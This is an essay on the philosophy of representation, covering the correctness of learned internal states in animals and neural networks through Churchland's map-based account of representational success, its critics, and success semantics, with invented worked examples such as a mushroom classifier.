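# Truth or success: what makes the learned internal states of animals and neural networks correct

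## What it means for an internal state to be right or wrong

Brains and artificial neural networks learn to sort things into kinds. A bird learns which berries make it sick, and an image program learns to tell one face from another. In both cases, an internal state comes to vary with the kind of thing in front of the learner and influences what the learner does. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call such states representations because they seem to stand for things outside the learner.

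A statement is correct if it is true, but it is much less clear what makes a learned internal state correct. Some philosophers hold that such a state is true or false in the way a statement is. Others hold that it only succeeds or fails at sorting things and guiding action, and that "true" is the wrong word for it. There are also several positions in between. Philosophers also disagree about whether the human ability to make true-or-false claims rests on an earlier sorting ability that involved no claims.

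### Content, vehicle and proposition

The content of an internal state is what the state is about and how it presents that thing as being. The vehicle is the physical state that carries the content, such as a pattern of neural firing or the activity levels of units in an artificial network. People often confuse the two. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that researchers who study the insides of networks use "feature" sometimes for a direction in a network's activity and sometimes for a property of its input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The first use refers to a vehicle and the second to content. Researchers can know which units are active, what activates them and what they cause, and still disagree about what they represent.

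Contents also differ in kind. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, distinguishes propositional content, such as that a cab is approaching, from the smaller content of a concept such as *dog*, which is just dogs, or the property of being a dog. A proposition is the content of a statement or belief, and it is truth-apt, meaning it can be true or false. The concept *dog* is not truth-apt until somebody applies it to something. A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition, and very different attitudes can share a proposition. In an example from Williams and colleagues, believing that the house is on fire is quite unlike intending to set it on fire.

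Some content directs action instead of describing the world. An order to shut the door, for example, can be a bad order, but it is neither true nor false. Martínez calls such content imperative and content that informs indicative, and notes that a single state may have both. A state's correctness condition is whatever must hold for the state to count as right. Truth conditions are one kind of correctness condition, and whether there are others is part of the dispute.

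A state misrepresents when its content does not fit the situation it is applied to. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The paper is the target, the thing the state is aimed at on that occasion, but the content is *cat*. Many philosophers hold that a state that could never misrepresent would not be a representation.

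This requirement rules out the simplest account of content, on which a state represents whatever it correlates with. Suppose a horse in bad light sets off the same brain activity that dogs normally do. The activity then correlates with dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light, and if that is its content, it was not wrong when the horse set it off. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that it applies equally to the internal states of machine-learning models. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, make a similar point with a person who puts on prism glasses and reaches to the left for an object on the right. The wearer's visual states carry as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, so information alone cannot explain why we say the wearer's visual system has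 got the position wrong.

### How a small network learns to sort

Take a network that sorts photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous. (The network is an invented example, and so are all its figures.) Each photograph enters as an input vector, a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels makes 10,000 numbers. These go to a hidden layer of, say, 20 units, which lies between the input and the output. Each hidden unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, the strength of that particular connection, then adds up the products and squashes the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

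h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀)

The x's are the pixel values, the w's are the unit's weights, f is the squashing function and h is the unit's activity. A single output unit does the same with the 20 hidden activities and produces one number. The program prints "poisonous" if that number is above 0.5 and "edible" otherwise.

The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. The most widely used method of improving them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains, is backpropagation. It needs a training set of photographs that people have already labelled, here with 1 for poisonous and 0 for edible. Suppose a photograph has the label 1 and the network's output is 0.3. The error signal is the difference, 0.7. The algorithm then changes every weight slightly, in the direction that would have brought the output closer to the label. For a weight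 between a hidden unit and the output unit, a common rule is:

change in weight = learning rate × (label − output) × activity of the hidden unit

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a hidden activity of 0.8, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.056. For the weights between pixels and hidden units, the algorithm first calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the error, then adjusts that unit's incoming weights accordingly. The method is called backpropagation because it works backward from the output error to these earlier weights.

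After many thousands of such changes, most photographs of poisonous mushrooms produce patterns of hidden activity in one region of activation space, and most photographs of edible ones produce patterns in another. Activation space is the space of all possible activity patterns in the hidden layer, and the 20 hidden activities for a photograph give its point in that space. State R is any pattern in the first region. It is a vehicle that nobody designed. The learning rule does arithmetic on pixels and labels, without reference to poison or mushrooms, and any regularity in the pixels that reduces the error can end up in the weights.

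### Poisonous, wet ground or "avoid"

On 1,000 new photographs from the forest that supplied the training set, the network gets 950 right. In a second forest its score falls to 60 per cent, because the poisonous mushrooms in the training photographs mostly stood on wet ground and the edible ones on dry, and that pattern is much weaker in the second forest. For simplicity, suppose that R occurs for all and only the photographs that show wet ground, and that each forest supplies 500 mushrooms of each kind.

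| | Wet ground (R occurs, output "poisonous") | Dry ground (no R, output "edible") |
|---|---|---|
| First forest, poisonous | 475 | 25 |
| First forest, edible | 25 | 475 |
| Second forest, poisonous | 400 | 100 |
| Second forest, edible | 300 | 200 |

Real networks also fail in this way. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call the failure shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) studies it using bird photographs whose background matches the label in 95 per cent of the training images.

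Whether R was wrong depends on what it meant. If R meant *poisonous* and its absence meant *edible*, the network misrepresented 50 mushrooms in the first forest and 400 in the second. If R meant *wet ground*, it was right every time in both forests, and the error was in the next step, from wet ground to the word "poisonous". On either reading, the printed word is wrong 400 times in the second forest, because people settled its meaning before training began, which they did not do for R. A third possibility is that R meant *avoid*. R is then a sort of instruction and cannot be false, though it is bad advice for the 300 edible mushrooms on wet ground.

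The choice affects how we explain the failure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that treats two different shapes as the same, and suggests that this misrepresentation may help explain the network's wrong label. The mushroom network's failure can be explained in the same way if R meant *poisonous*, but not if R meant *wet ground*, because in that case R misrepresented nothing.

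Wet ground sets R off, but this does not yet show that R is about wet ground, because what triggers a state may only be evidence for what the state is about. Experienced mushroom pickers also look at the ground, and when they conclude that a mushroom is poisonous, their conclusion is about the mushroom. Surroundings do carry information about what a mushroom is. *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning* (Chiu, Heil and colleagues, 2024) reports that real networks trained to identify fungi went from 65.5 to 69.1 per cent correct on validation images when the habitat, the material the fungus grew on, the date and the location were added to the photographs. But R does not respond at all to the mushroom itself, which makes *poisonous* harder to defend as its content than it would be for the human picker.

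A creature's behaviour and history can fit several different contents equally well, which is known as the indeterminacy problem. Artiga illustrates it in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* with the dragonfly. Certain neurons in a dragonfly fire only when a target of the right size moves through the right part of its visual field. Their firing sends the dragonfly on a path that catches the prey about 95 per cent of the time. If we assume for simplicity that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes, the firing could mean that there is a mosquito around, or something nutritious, or a small black thing. Each of these would help explain why evolution kept the neurons.

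Artiga divides the problem in two. The horizontal problem is that any link in the causal chain leading to the state could be its content. For the dragonfly, the chain runs from the insect outside to the pattern of light on the eye, and for the mushroom network, it runs from damp soil to dark pixels in the lower part of an image. The vertical problem is that even a single link has several properties that could be the content, since the same mosquito is nutritious, small and not poisonous. Saying that the state represents all of these together gives it a single content, but one that no biologist would attribute to a dragonfly. Artiga treats this as a different sort of failure, which he calls the adequacy problem. Another possible reply is that such states have no determinate content, but then there would often be no fact about which of their occurrences were errors. For example, when a pellet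 sets off the dragonfly's neurons, their response is an error if it means *mosquito* but not if it means *small black thing*.

### Four kinds of success

Even when a state's content is settled, "right" can mean several things. Truth belongs to propositions and does not come in degrees, whereas accuracy is a match between a representation and its object and does come in degrees, as with a portrait or a map. Crane, in *Is perception a propositional attitude?*, uses this difference to argue that perceptual experience can be accurate or inaccurate without having a content that is true or false. He adds that a picture, unlike a proposition, cannot be negated or joined to another by "or". Kalpokas (2020), in *Perception as a propositional attitude*, replies that a description can also be more or less accurate, depending on how many true propositions it includes. A picture's content might likewise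 be a large set of propositions, such as one about the shape of the desk and another about where the door is. This reply shows that degrees of accuracy are compatible with propositional content, but not that pictures or experiences have such content. Crane can respond that a sentence can describe a picture's content without the picture being anything like a sentence.

Categorisation success means sorting items as the task, the training signal or the creature's needs require. The figure of 950 out of 1,000 measures it. (Machine-learning researchers call that share "accuracy", but Crane and Kalpokas use the word differently.) We can measure categorisation success without deciding what R represents, or whether R represents anything.

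An action or policy succeeds in practice when it reaches its goal, and a system that sorts more accurately can be less successful. FungiCLEF is a contest in identifying fungi from photographs. Its scoring rules, published on the ImageCLEF website, give a penalty of 100 for mistaking a poisonous species for an edible one and a penalty of 1 for the opposite mistake. The invented network would therefore receive a penalty of 10,300 in the second forest, with 100 for each of the 100 poisonous mushrooms it passed as edible and 1 for each of the 300 edible ones it rejected. A program that printed "poisonous" for every photograph would be right only half the time, but its penalty would be 500. Results from the real contest show a milder form of this mismatch. On the public test images, Chiu and colleagues' system named the right class in 79.0 per cent of cases and a rival system in 70.8 per cent,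 yet the rival's penalty for confusing poisonous with edible species was less than half of theirs.

Natural selection can also favour inaccurate internal states. Nesse (2018) argues in *The smoke detector principle* that evolved defences such as anxiety and vomiting should produce many false alarms, because an unnecessary response does little harm and a missing one may be fatal. An animal with an internal state that means a predator is near may therefore be better off if that state is often false.

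### Three questions that need separate answers

Much of the literature conflates three questions. The first is what gives a state its content. Possible answers include its causes, the history of selection or training behind it, and how the rest of the system uses it. The second is whether to assess a state that has content for truth, for accuracy or merely for usefulness. The third is whether explicit true-or-false claims depend on an earlier capacity to treat things as belonging to kinds without forming a proposition about them (pre-propositional categorisation).

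Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone could hold that R meant *poisonous* because training rewarded it for coinciding with poison, and conclude that R was false of the 300 edible mushrooms on wet ground. Someone else could accept the same account of R's content but argue that R was not false, because it never amounted to a proposition. The question about dependence is also ambiguous, since it could be about which comes first in time or about which is built out of the other. If infants sort objects before they can speak, sorting comes first in time, but their later claims may not be built out of it.

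Paul Churchland, a philosopher who works closely with neuroscience, replaces truth with representational success, which a learned space has when the distances within it preserve similarities in the world. Defenders of success semantics keep truth but define it through action, so that a belief's truth condition is whatever would make the actions based on it succeed. Teleosemanticists hold that content depends on function, meaning what selection or learning favoured a state or mechanism for doing. Other philosophers hold that nothing is true or false until there is a language to say it in. Their opponents answer that anything that sorts a mushroom as poisonous already represents that it is poisonous, which is either true or false. Crane takes a position between these two, allowing contents that are accurate or inaccurate but not propositional. Theorists who model evolution and learning mathematically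 disagree about whether the states that serve a creature best also tend to match the world. Some philosophers think that explicit claims depend on pre-propositional categorisation. Others think that something must already be able to make judgements before it can categorise things, as opposed to merely reacting differently to them.

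## Churchland's case for representation without truth

Paul Churchland reached his replacement for truth through reliabilism, a theory of knowledge he takes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. According to reliabilism in its simplest form, knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process. Someone who looks at a stopped clock and happens to get the right time has a true belief but does not know the time, because reading a stopped clock rarely produces true beliefs. Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman, in *Reflections on Neurocomputational Reliabilism* (2011), explain reliability as a ratio, so a process that produces 80 true beliefs out of 100 is 80 per cent reliable.

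On this definition, all knowledge requires beliefs, and therefore propositions. In *What Happens to Reliabilism When It Is Liberated from the Propositional Attitudes?*, a chapter of his book *Neurophilosophy at Work*, Churchland (2007) argues that most knowledge, in people as well as in animals, has nothing to do with propositions. He wants to keep Goldman's requirement that knowledge come from a reliable source, but he must then say what the source reliably produces, if not truth.

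### Octopuses, drivers and craftsmen

Churchland begins with skills that people have but cannot explain, such as riding a bicycle or recognising faces, voices and smells. A traditional philosopher can treat recognition as a way of forming beliefs, so that someone who recognises Mary comes to believe that Mary is there. Churchland thinks this stops being plausible once we consider other animals. An octopus sees and feels its way through kelp and rocks, and he calls it "romantic nonsense" to suppose that its senses produce one propositional attitude after another. He regards language as the original system for expressing such attitudes, and points out that it has been extraordinarily difficult to teach other species the normal use of human language.

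Churchland argues that people are in the same position for much of the day. He describes an hour at his lathe and drill press, shaping and balancing a small lead disk for a gyroscope. What he saw guided his hands throughout, but he may not have formed any propositional attitudes, except perhaps when he wondered when his wife would be home for dinner. On a long drive, he can spend twenty miles thinking about Hume's argument against miracles and then remember nothing of the road. A basketball player guarding an opponent has no time to form beliefs and work out from them what to do. All these people must have had knowledge of their surroundings, since their movements fitted them so well. He adds the case of people who have lost language through a stroke but can still cook and play chess.

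Churchland also challenges the traditional view that perceiving consists in forming propositional attitudes. He asks how many we form each second, what happens to them afterwards, and whether each sense forms its own or all the senses feed a central system. If the traditional view is right, these questions have factual answers, but its defenders have not supplied them.

The examples differ in how much they prove. The driver's lack of memory shows that he did not store what he saw, but he may still have believed for a moment that the car ahead was braking. The basketball player's lack of time is evidence against conscious step-by-step reasoning, but not against fast, unconscious beliefs. The octopus's inability to learn a language matters only if propositional attitudes require something like a language, which is disputed. Together, the cases make it likely that perception often guides action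 without any judgement that the perceiver could report. Churchland accepts that perception sometimes leads to propositional attitudes, but he thinks that these depend on a deeper kind of activity that also occurs without them.

### The face network

Churchland identifies this deeper activity with the kind of processing done by the mushroom network. The list of a layer's activities at any moment, which he calls an activation vector, represents what is in front of the creature now. The connection weights change much more slowly and contain the creature's general knowledge of the world. He writes that activation vectors and weight settings are not the sort of thing that has a truth value, and neither are the regions into which training divides an activation space.

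Churchland gives little argument for his claim that the content of an activation vector is not a proposition, and the claim needs more. A written sentence can be true even though the ink marks that carry it are only shapes, because the marks have a content. Likewise, an activation vector is a list of numbers, but its content could still be a proposition. Churchland's real argument is that he can explain what these vectors represent, and what makes them right or wrong, without mentioning propositions.

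His main example is a network that Cottrell and Metcalfe trained to recognise faces. Its middle layer had eighty units, so each image became a point in an eighty-dimensional space. The roughly 100 images showed male faces, female faces and things that were not faces. The points were scattered throughout the space before training, but afterwards the images without faces lay together in a small region where the units were nearly inactive. Male and female faces occupied neighbouring regions that did not overlap. Within these regions, photographs of the same person clustered tightly around a single point, which Churchland calls a prototype.

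The regions form a hierarchy, with Mary's small region inside the region for female faces, which lies inside the region for faces in general. For Churchland, this arrangement is the network's conceptual framework, and a concept is a volume within it. Typical examples lie near the middle of the volume and unusual ones towards the edge, so a masculine-looking woman's face falls close to the boundary with the male region.

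The trained network could also fill in missing parts of a face. Given a photograph of Mary with a bar across her eyes that covered 20 per cent of her face, it still identified her. Decoding the activity in its middle layer back into an image gave a picture of her whole face, including the eyes, that was imperfect but close to how she usually looked. Churchland calls this vector completion and compares it to inferring the best explanation of the evidence. He explains it as a disposition to respond to an incomplete input as if it were a complete instance of the nearest prototype, though for emphasis he first talks as if the network believed that faces have eyes.

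If Mary's eyes had been closed behind the bar, the network would presumably still have filled in open eyes. Its response would have been wrong in some way, and an account of representation without truth has to explain how it was wrong.

### Why success in action is not enough

A representation could be counted as right if it leads to successful behaviour. Some pragmatists defined truth this way, and Churchland could have kept their account but dropped the word "truth". He describes himself as "at least a closet pragmatist", but he rejects the idea for three reasons.

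Churchland rejects defining an accurate representation as one that leads to successful behaviour. "Behavioural success" is vague, and representations guide behaviour only in combination, so it is hard to attribute a success to any one of them. His main reason is that the definition would stop us from using accuracy to explain success. Suppose an octopus finds its way back to its den because it has an accurate representation of the reef. If "accurate" means only "leads to successful behaviour", this explanation says only that the octopus succeeded because it had the sort of representation that leads to success. The same problem arises for failure, which we often want to explain by something the animal got wrong. Churchland therefore needs a standard of accuracy that he can state without mentioning behaviour.

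### Representations as maps

Churchland takes his standard of accuracy from road maps. A road map of Los Angeles is accurate to the degree that the distances between lines and junctions on the paper are proportional to the distances between the corresponding roads and junctions in the city. The map's accuracy is not mysterious, even though the map contains no statements.

A map's accuracy does not depend on how it was made. Churchland imagines spilling a spoonful of spaghetti on a sheet of paper and finding that the noodles have landed in the exact pattern of the Los Angeles freeways. The noodles form an accurate map, although nobody should trust it without checking it against a better source. The map is not knowledge, because it came about by accident. Churchland therefore returns to reliabilism and counts a learned space as general knowledge of some part of the world if it maps that part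 successfully and the learning process that shaped it reliably produces roughly accurate maps.

Churchland proposes that a trained activation space is a map with many more dimensions than an ordinary map. It maps a range of possible faces, colours or sounds, and distance within it stands for difference. The space represents successfully to the degree that the distances between its prototypes match real differences between the things they stand for. Success therefore comes in degrees, and it belongs to the whole arrangement because a single point has no distances to preserve.

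The following invented figures show how this works for three people. The second column gives the differences between their faces, measured by some agreed method. The other columns give the distances between the points their photographs produce in two networks. Only proportions matter, so each column gives its distances as fractions of the longest.

| Pair | Difference between faces | Distance in network A | Distance in network B |
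|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and Janet | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Mary and Carl | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Janet and Carl | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In *Neurosemantics*, another essay in the book, Churchland gives a formula for comparing the spaces of two networks, and it also works for comparing a space with the world. For each pair, divide the gap between the two distances by their sum. Then average the results and subtract the average from 1:

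similarity = 1 − average of |d − d′| / (d + d′)

For network A, the three fractions are 0.1/0.5, 0/2.0 and 0.1/1.7. Their average is about 0.09, so A scores 0.91. Network B, which puts Mary beside Carl and far from Janet, scores 0.56.

Churchland also needs a standard for a single activation, such as the pattern that one photograph of Mary produces. This is easy at the retina, where the pattern is a kind of picture. Patterns deeper in the system do not look like anything, and he compares each one to a point on a road map. The point at grid reference G-17 stands for a particular place only because of its distances from the roads and junctions around it. A pattern in the middle layer likewise gets its content from its position among the prototypes. The pattern is successful if its cause is the kind of thing that the map as a whole assigns to that position.

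On this account, the error in the case of Mary's closed eyes would be that the pattern's position stood for a face with open eyes when hers were closed. Some errors are more fundamental, because the map itself is bad. People who believed that the Earth stood still saw the Sun move downward in the evening, which Churchland counts as a misperception that came from their framework. His condition for a single activation to be correct is close to what others would call being true of something, so he may have renamed truth instead of replacing it.

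### Can two spaces share a content?

If content depends on position in a space, two people share a concept only if their spaces are alike. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued in *Holism* (1992) that Churchland had no way to tell whether two spaces are alike. Spaces are the same only if their dimensions are the same, and Fodor and Lepore took the dimensions to be meaningful properties, such as the width of a nose. To compare two spaces, we would first have to know whether their dimensions mean the same thing, but sameness of meaning was what Churchland had set out to explain.

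Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied with a method that does not depend on the dimensions. They gave two networks the same inputs, measured the distance between every pair of hidden-layer patterns in each network, and calculated the correlation between the two lists of distances. The networks did not need to have the same number of units, and the method did not require knowing what any unit responded to.

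Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Some networks received the light readings as 12 decimal numbers, others as 96 binary digits, and others in one of two further codes, much as different species might have different eyes. Among networks that used the same code, the correlations were all above 0.87. Across three of the four codes they were above 0.8, but those three codes were fairly similar to begin with. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden units had an average correlation of about 0.93 when they shared a code. Between the two codes in that experiment, the correlation was only about 0.3, and Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely reason. The results show that networks of different sizes can learn very similar arrangements, but they are weaker evidence that networks with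 very different input codes do so.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, answered that these experiments compared the wrong kind of space. The dimensions of an activation space are units, whereas those of a space of meanings are properties, and something's position in a space of meanings shows how far it has each property. Two brains with different numbers of neurons may be in similar states, but showing that those states mean similar things requires a further argument.

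They illustrate the difficulty with two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are. The second person also has views about how animate things are, and thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, yet their concepts of a rock seem very different. This example counts against Churchland's suggestion that we can compare spaces by fitting a smaller one inside a larger one. It is a much weaker objection to Laakso and Cottrell's measure, because the second person will put rocks unusually close to animals, which changes the distances and lowers the correlation.

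Churchland still has to explain why distances should have anything to do with meaning. Fodor holds that a concept is about socks because socks cause it to occur. Churchland replies in *Neurosemantics* that no law of nature connects socks directly with anything in a child's brain. The child must learn to tell socks from slippers, mittens and tea cosies by combining many cues, none of them reliable alone, and learning this means acquiring a structured space. He is probably right that the causal connection depends on such knowledge. But Fodor and Lepore could agree and still say that the knowledge is only the means by which socks come to cause the concept, and that the causal connection alone fixes what the concept is about.

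Another critic, Evan Tiffany, complained that Laakso and Cottrell had paired the points in two networks by the colour that caused each one, although Churchland wanted an account of shared meaning that did not depend on outside causes. Churchland responded with a way of pairing points that have no labels. He imagines two networks that have learned to recognise the members of four families. Each network has four prototype points, which form the corners of an irregular solid. He lays the longest edge of one solid along the longest edge of the other, then rotates one of them until the corners coincide. Corners that coincide have the same meaning, and if the solids match only roughly, the best fit gives a degree of similarity.

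This procedure gives an odd result for network B in the table. Without the names, B's three points form a triangle with sides of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0, and so do the three faces. B is therefore a perfect map of the faces, and a better one than A, if we match the point that Carl's photographs produce with Janet and the point that Janet's produce with Carl. On that matching, the space as a whole succeeds, but every activation for Janet or Carl is an error. It would be more natural to call B a bad map, but that requires pairing its points with whatever normally causes them, as Laakso and Cottrell did.

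Churchland accepts a similar result for road maps. If a chart of ancient canals on Mars happened to have the same shape as a map of Los Angeles, he would say the two portray their subjects identically. A map's shape alone does not determine its subject, and we cannot call the map inaccurate until we know what its subject is. His definition of success refers to "the relevant domain in the world", but the essay on reliabilism gives no rule for identifying that domain.

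### Equal success with different maps

Guarini and colleagues raise the separate problem that networks with differently arranged spaces can sort equally well. They trained networks to classify photographs of faces as male or female. Each network had 5,824 input units, one for every pixel, 60 hidden units and one output unit. Of the 101 original photographs, 89 were usable. One network was trained on 44 of these and then classified the other 45, and a second did the reverse. Each classified about 89 per cent of the new faces correctly.

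Guarini and colleagues examined the hidden layers using cluster plots. These are tree diagrams that join each face to its nearest neighbour in activation space, then join the resulting pairs to their nearest neighbours, and so on. The trees for the two networks differed in important ways, perhaps partly because the networks were trained on different photographs. But the same thing happened when they trained networks on all 89 images from different random starting weights, even though these networks classified every image correctly.

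Guarini and colleagues note that two theories that contradict each other cannot both be true, whereas two conflicting arrangements of the same faces can apparently be equally successful. They think Churchland might be happy to accept this. Their main objection is that we can call a network reliable at classifying faces without knowing anything about the distances inside it, just as we can say that a two-year-old can tell boys from girls without examining her brain. If good sorting always counts as evidence of a good map, then sorting alone determines whether the network represents well, and Churchland is close to the behavioural standard he rejected. But if two networks can sort perfectly and yet differ in representational success, that success seems to have little to do with reliability.

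They add that Churchland has not said how to measure distance in an activation space, where the choice is less obvious than on a road map. Suppose (again with invented figures) that Mary's pattern differs from Janet's by 0.3 on one unit and 0.4 on another, and from Carl's by 0.6 on a single unit. The straight-line distance to Janet is the square root of 0.3² + 0.4², or 0.5, and the distance to Carl is 0.6, so Janet is closer. City-block distance, which adds the differences, is 0.7 for Janet and 0.6 for Carl, so Carl is closer. Churchland appears to assume the straight-line measure, but he gives no reason to prefer it. There are also many ways to measure how alike two faces are, and without a preferred one it is unclear what it means to preserve their similarities.

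The experiment is less decisive than this argument because it was small and Guarini and colleagues compared the trees by inspection. Laakso and Cottrell had already warned that tree diagrams allow only an "eyeball" comparison, which is why they used correlations. Slight changes in distance can change which face is nearest to another, so two networks might have different trees even if most of their distances match closely.

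Defining reliability is also different from explaining it, as Guarini and colleagues point out. They make a good case that "reliable" does not mean "representationally successful". But Churchland rejected the behavioural standard because he wanted to explain why creatures succeed, and distances inside a network may still help with that. Guarini and colleagues allow for a weaker version of this explanation. If many different sets of similarities would serve equally well, we can say that a network is reliable because it captured one of them, but not because it captured *the* similarities between faces.

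Researchers now have many more ways to compare spaces, but they have not settled on one. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed a method of comparing brain recordings with computer models that has become popular in neuroscience. Like Laakso and Cottrell's method, it is based on the geometry of the responses. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams reports that a recent review found well over 30 methods in use. Some are nearly the same, but others are used to answer different questions, and Williams thinks that no single measure is enough. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how such comparisons can mislead researchers about the mechanisms involved. For Churchland's account, this means that a space may only ever be successful according to some measure.

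### Language models and mushrooms

The philosopher Matthew Brown, whose dissertation Churchland supervised, argues that the account applies well to today's large language models (*Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, Blog of the American Philosophical Association, April 2026). He relies on the version in Churchland's later book *Plato's Camera* (2012), where concepts are dense regions in a high-dimensional map and thinking is transforming one activation vector into another. Language models use newer designs than the networks Churchland studied, but Brown considers most of the changes philosophically unimportant because these models still consist of layers of units with weighted connections.

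Brown argues that if Churchland is right, transforming vectors in a suitable space is reasoning, and the space is the model of the world. This is his reply to the common claims that language models cannot reason because they do not follow logical rules, or cannot know anything because they have no model of the world. He allows that a language model's knowledge would be second-hand, because it would come through human language, which Churchland often criticised as a poor medium for representing things.

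Brown's argument is conditional, and he offers no measurements of the spaces inside language models. His argument also makes the lack of a rule for choosing the relevant domain a more pressing problem. A language model could have a map of how people use words, of the things they write about, or of both. If most of its training texts repeated the same mistake, its space might be an excellent map of those texts and a poor map of the world. We would have to decide what the space was a map of before we could say whether it had succeeded.

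The same choice arises for the mushroom network on a smaller scale. On Churchland's account, state R was neither true nor false when it occurred in the second forest. Whether it was successful depends on what its space maps. We cannot tell this from the division into two regions, because the single distance between them fits any pair of contrasting kinds, whether poisonous and edible or wet and dry. We would have to look at the arrangement inside the regions.

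Suppose photographs of soaked ground lie at one end of the space, photographs of very dry ground at the other and photographs of damp ground in between, whatever mushroom is growing there. Distances in the space then preserve similarities between kinds of ground but not between mushrooms, because the same mushroom would have a different position if it grew somewhere drier. On this reading, R was successful every time it occurred, and Churchland can explain the lower score in the second forest without defining success by behaviour. The network's map of the ground was as good as before, but the ground predicted poison less well. Someone who insists that the relevant domain is poison will say the network had a poor map all along.

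## Truth conditions defined by successful action

Churchland refused to define accuracy in terms of successful behaviour because he wanted accuracy to explain that success. Defenders of success semantics, however, do define truth in terms of successful action. On their view, a belief's truth condition is whatever must hold for the actions based on it to succeed.

The idea goes back to a remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey in *Facts and Propositions* (1927). If a chicken stops eating a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it, we might say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous. Ramsey suggests that any set of actions that is useful if and only if p is the case could be called a belief that p, and that this belief is true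 if p is the case.

Ramsey wanted to explain why a belief has one content and not another. He held that calling a statement true adds nothing to making the statement, so he saw no separate problem about truth. Dokic and Engel (2004) stress in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* that his theory is about the conditions under which a belief is true, not about what truth is. The theory does not imply that a true belief is simply a useful one. A belief's truth condition depends on all the actions it could lead to, so a belief can be useful in one situation and still be false. For example, a soldier who falsely believes that he will not be hurt may fight better for it, but the same belief would serve him badly if he wanted to stay unhurt.

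Ramsey offered his suggestion only for beliefs like the chicken's. He then set these aside to discuss beliefs that people express in words.

### Whyte's principle

J. T. Whyte's *Success Semantics* (1990) extended the suggestion to all beliefs. Whyte's principle is that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, for any desire, the action the belief and desire would together cause fulfils that desire. Ramsey had identified the chicken's belief with its behaviour, whereas Whyte treats a belief as an internal state that causes behaviour. Shojaeenejad (2017) explains that this state could be neural, and that it has its content because of the way it tends to combine with the agent's desires.

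The words "any desire" are essential. Suppose a cook believes that a pot of water is boiling. The first two rows of this table follow an example in González de Prado Salas's *Still Unsuccessful* (2018), and the third is added here.

| The cook's desire | Action | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| To eat cooked pasta | Puts pasta in the pot | Boiling water, pasta that is not rotten, fairly normal air pressure |
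| To mark 100°C on a thermometer | Stands it in the pot | Boiling water, little salt, fairly normal air pressure |
| To show a child what boiling looks like | Lifts the lid | Boiling water, a child who is looking |

If the cook only ever wanted pasta, her state could just as well mean that the water is boiling and the pasta is fresh. But rotten pasta would not spoil the thermometer measurement, so freshness is not part of what the state means. Neither is the lack of salt, which matters for the measurement but not for cooking the pasta. Both actions depend on air pressure, since water boils at a much lower temperature when the pressure is very low. But boiling water would bubble for the child at any pressure, so the only requirement common to all three actions is that the water is boiling.

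An action can also succeed by luck when the belief behind it is false. In another of González de Prado Salas's examples, a traveller thinks the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because his watch is an hour fast. Whyte's defenders reply that the actions this belief could lead to would not all succeed unless it were true.

Churchland's worry about circularity applies to these theories too. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that they tie content too closely to success for content to explain it, and *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* defends them against his argument. The cook example suggests one possible defence. Her being right about the water explains why her pasta was a success, and this explanation is informative because the content of her belief also depends on how she would act in other situations, such as those involving thermometers or children.

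### A rat and a lever

José Luis Bermúdez applies success semantics to creatures without language in *Thinking Without Words* (2003). In the chapter *Ascribing Thoughts to Nonlinguistic Creatures Toward an Ontology*, he considers a version on which the content of a desire is its satisfaction condition and the content of a belief is its utility condition, which is what would have to be the case for the desires associated with the belief to be satisfied. Bermúdez thinks success semantics is probably too simple to be right about human thought but may be right about animals, a strategy that Butterfill's 2004 review of the book describes as recycling.

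A hungry rat has learned to press a lever for food pellets. Its desire is satisfied if it gets food. Pressing the lever satisfies this desire if and only if it delivers food, so the rat believes that pressing the lever delivers food. If an experimenter disconnects the lever overnight, this belief becomes false although nothing in the rat has changed, and in the morning the rat will press the lever and get nothing.

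The rat's state might instead mean that pressing the lever brings something good. An experimenter could test this by making the rat thirsty instead of hungry. If the rat then ignores the lever, "something good" is too broad. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, Bermúdez and others think that studying what animals discriminate can settle which description of an animal's belief is best. The philosopher Donald Davidson had argued that there was no principled way to choose between such descriptions.

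Some alternatives would pass any such test. Suppose the lever releases food by closing a switch. Then pressing it delivers food if and only if pressing it closes a switch that releases food. The rat surely has no beliefs about switches, but success alone does not rule out such beliefs. Bermúdez acknowledges that indeterminacy is a significant problem for existing versions of success semantics.

The rat's belief is about what an action will achieve, and González de Prado Salas accepts that success semantics works for beliefs of this kind. If the dispenser jams, the belief that pressing the lever now will bring food is false. The theory works less well for beliefs that are not about actions, such as the cook's belief about the water.

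### Obstacles that nobody thought of

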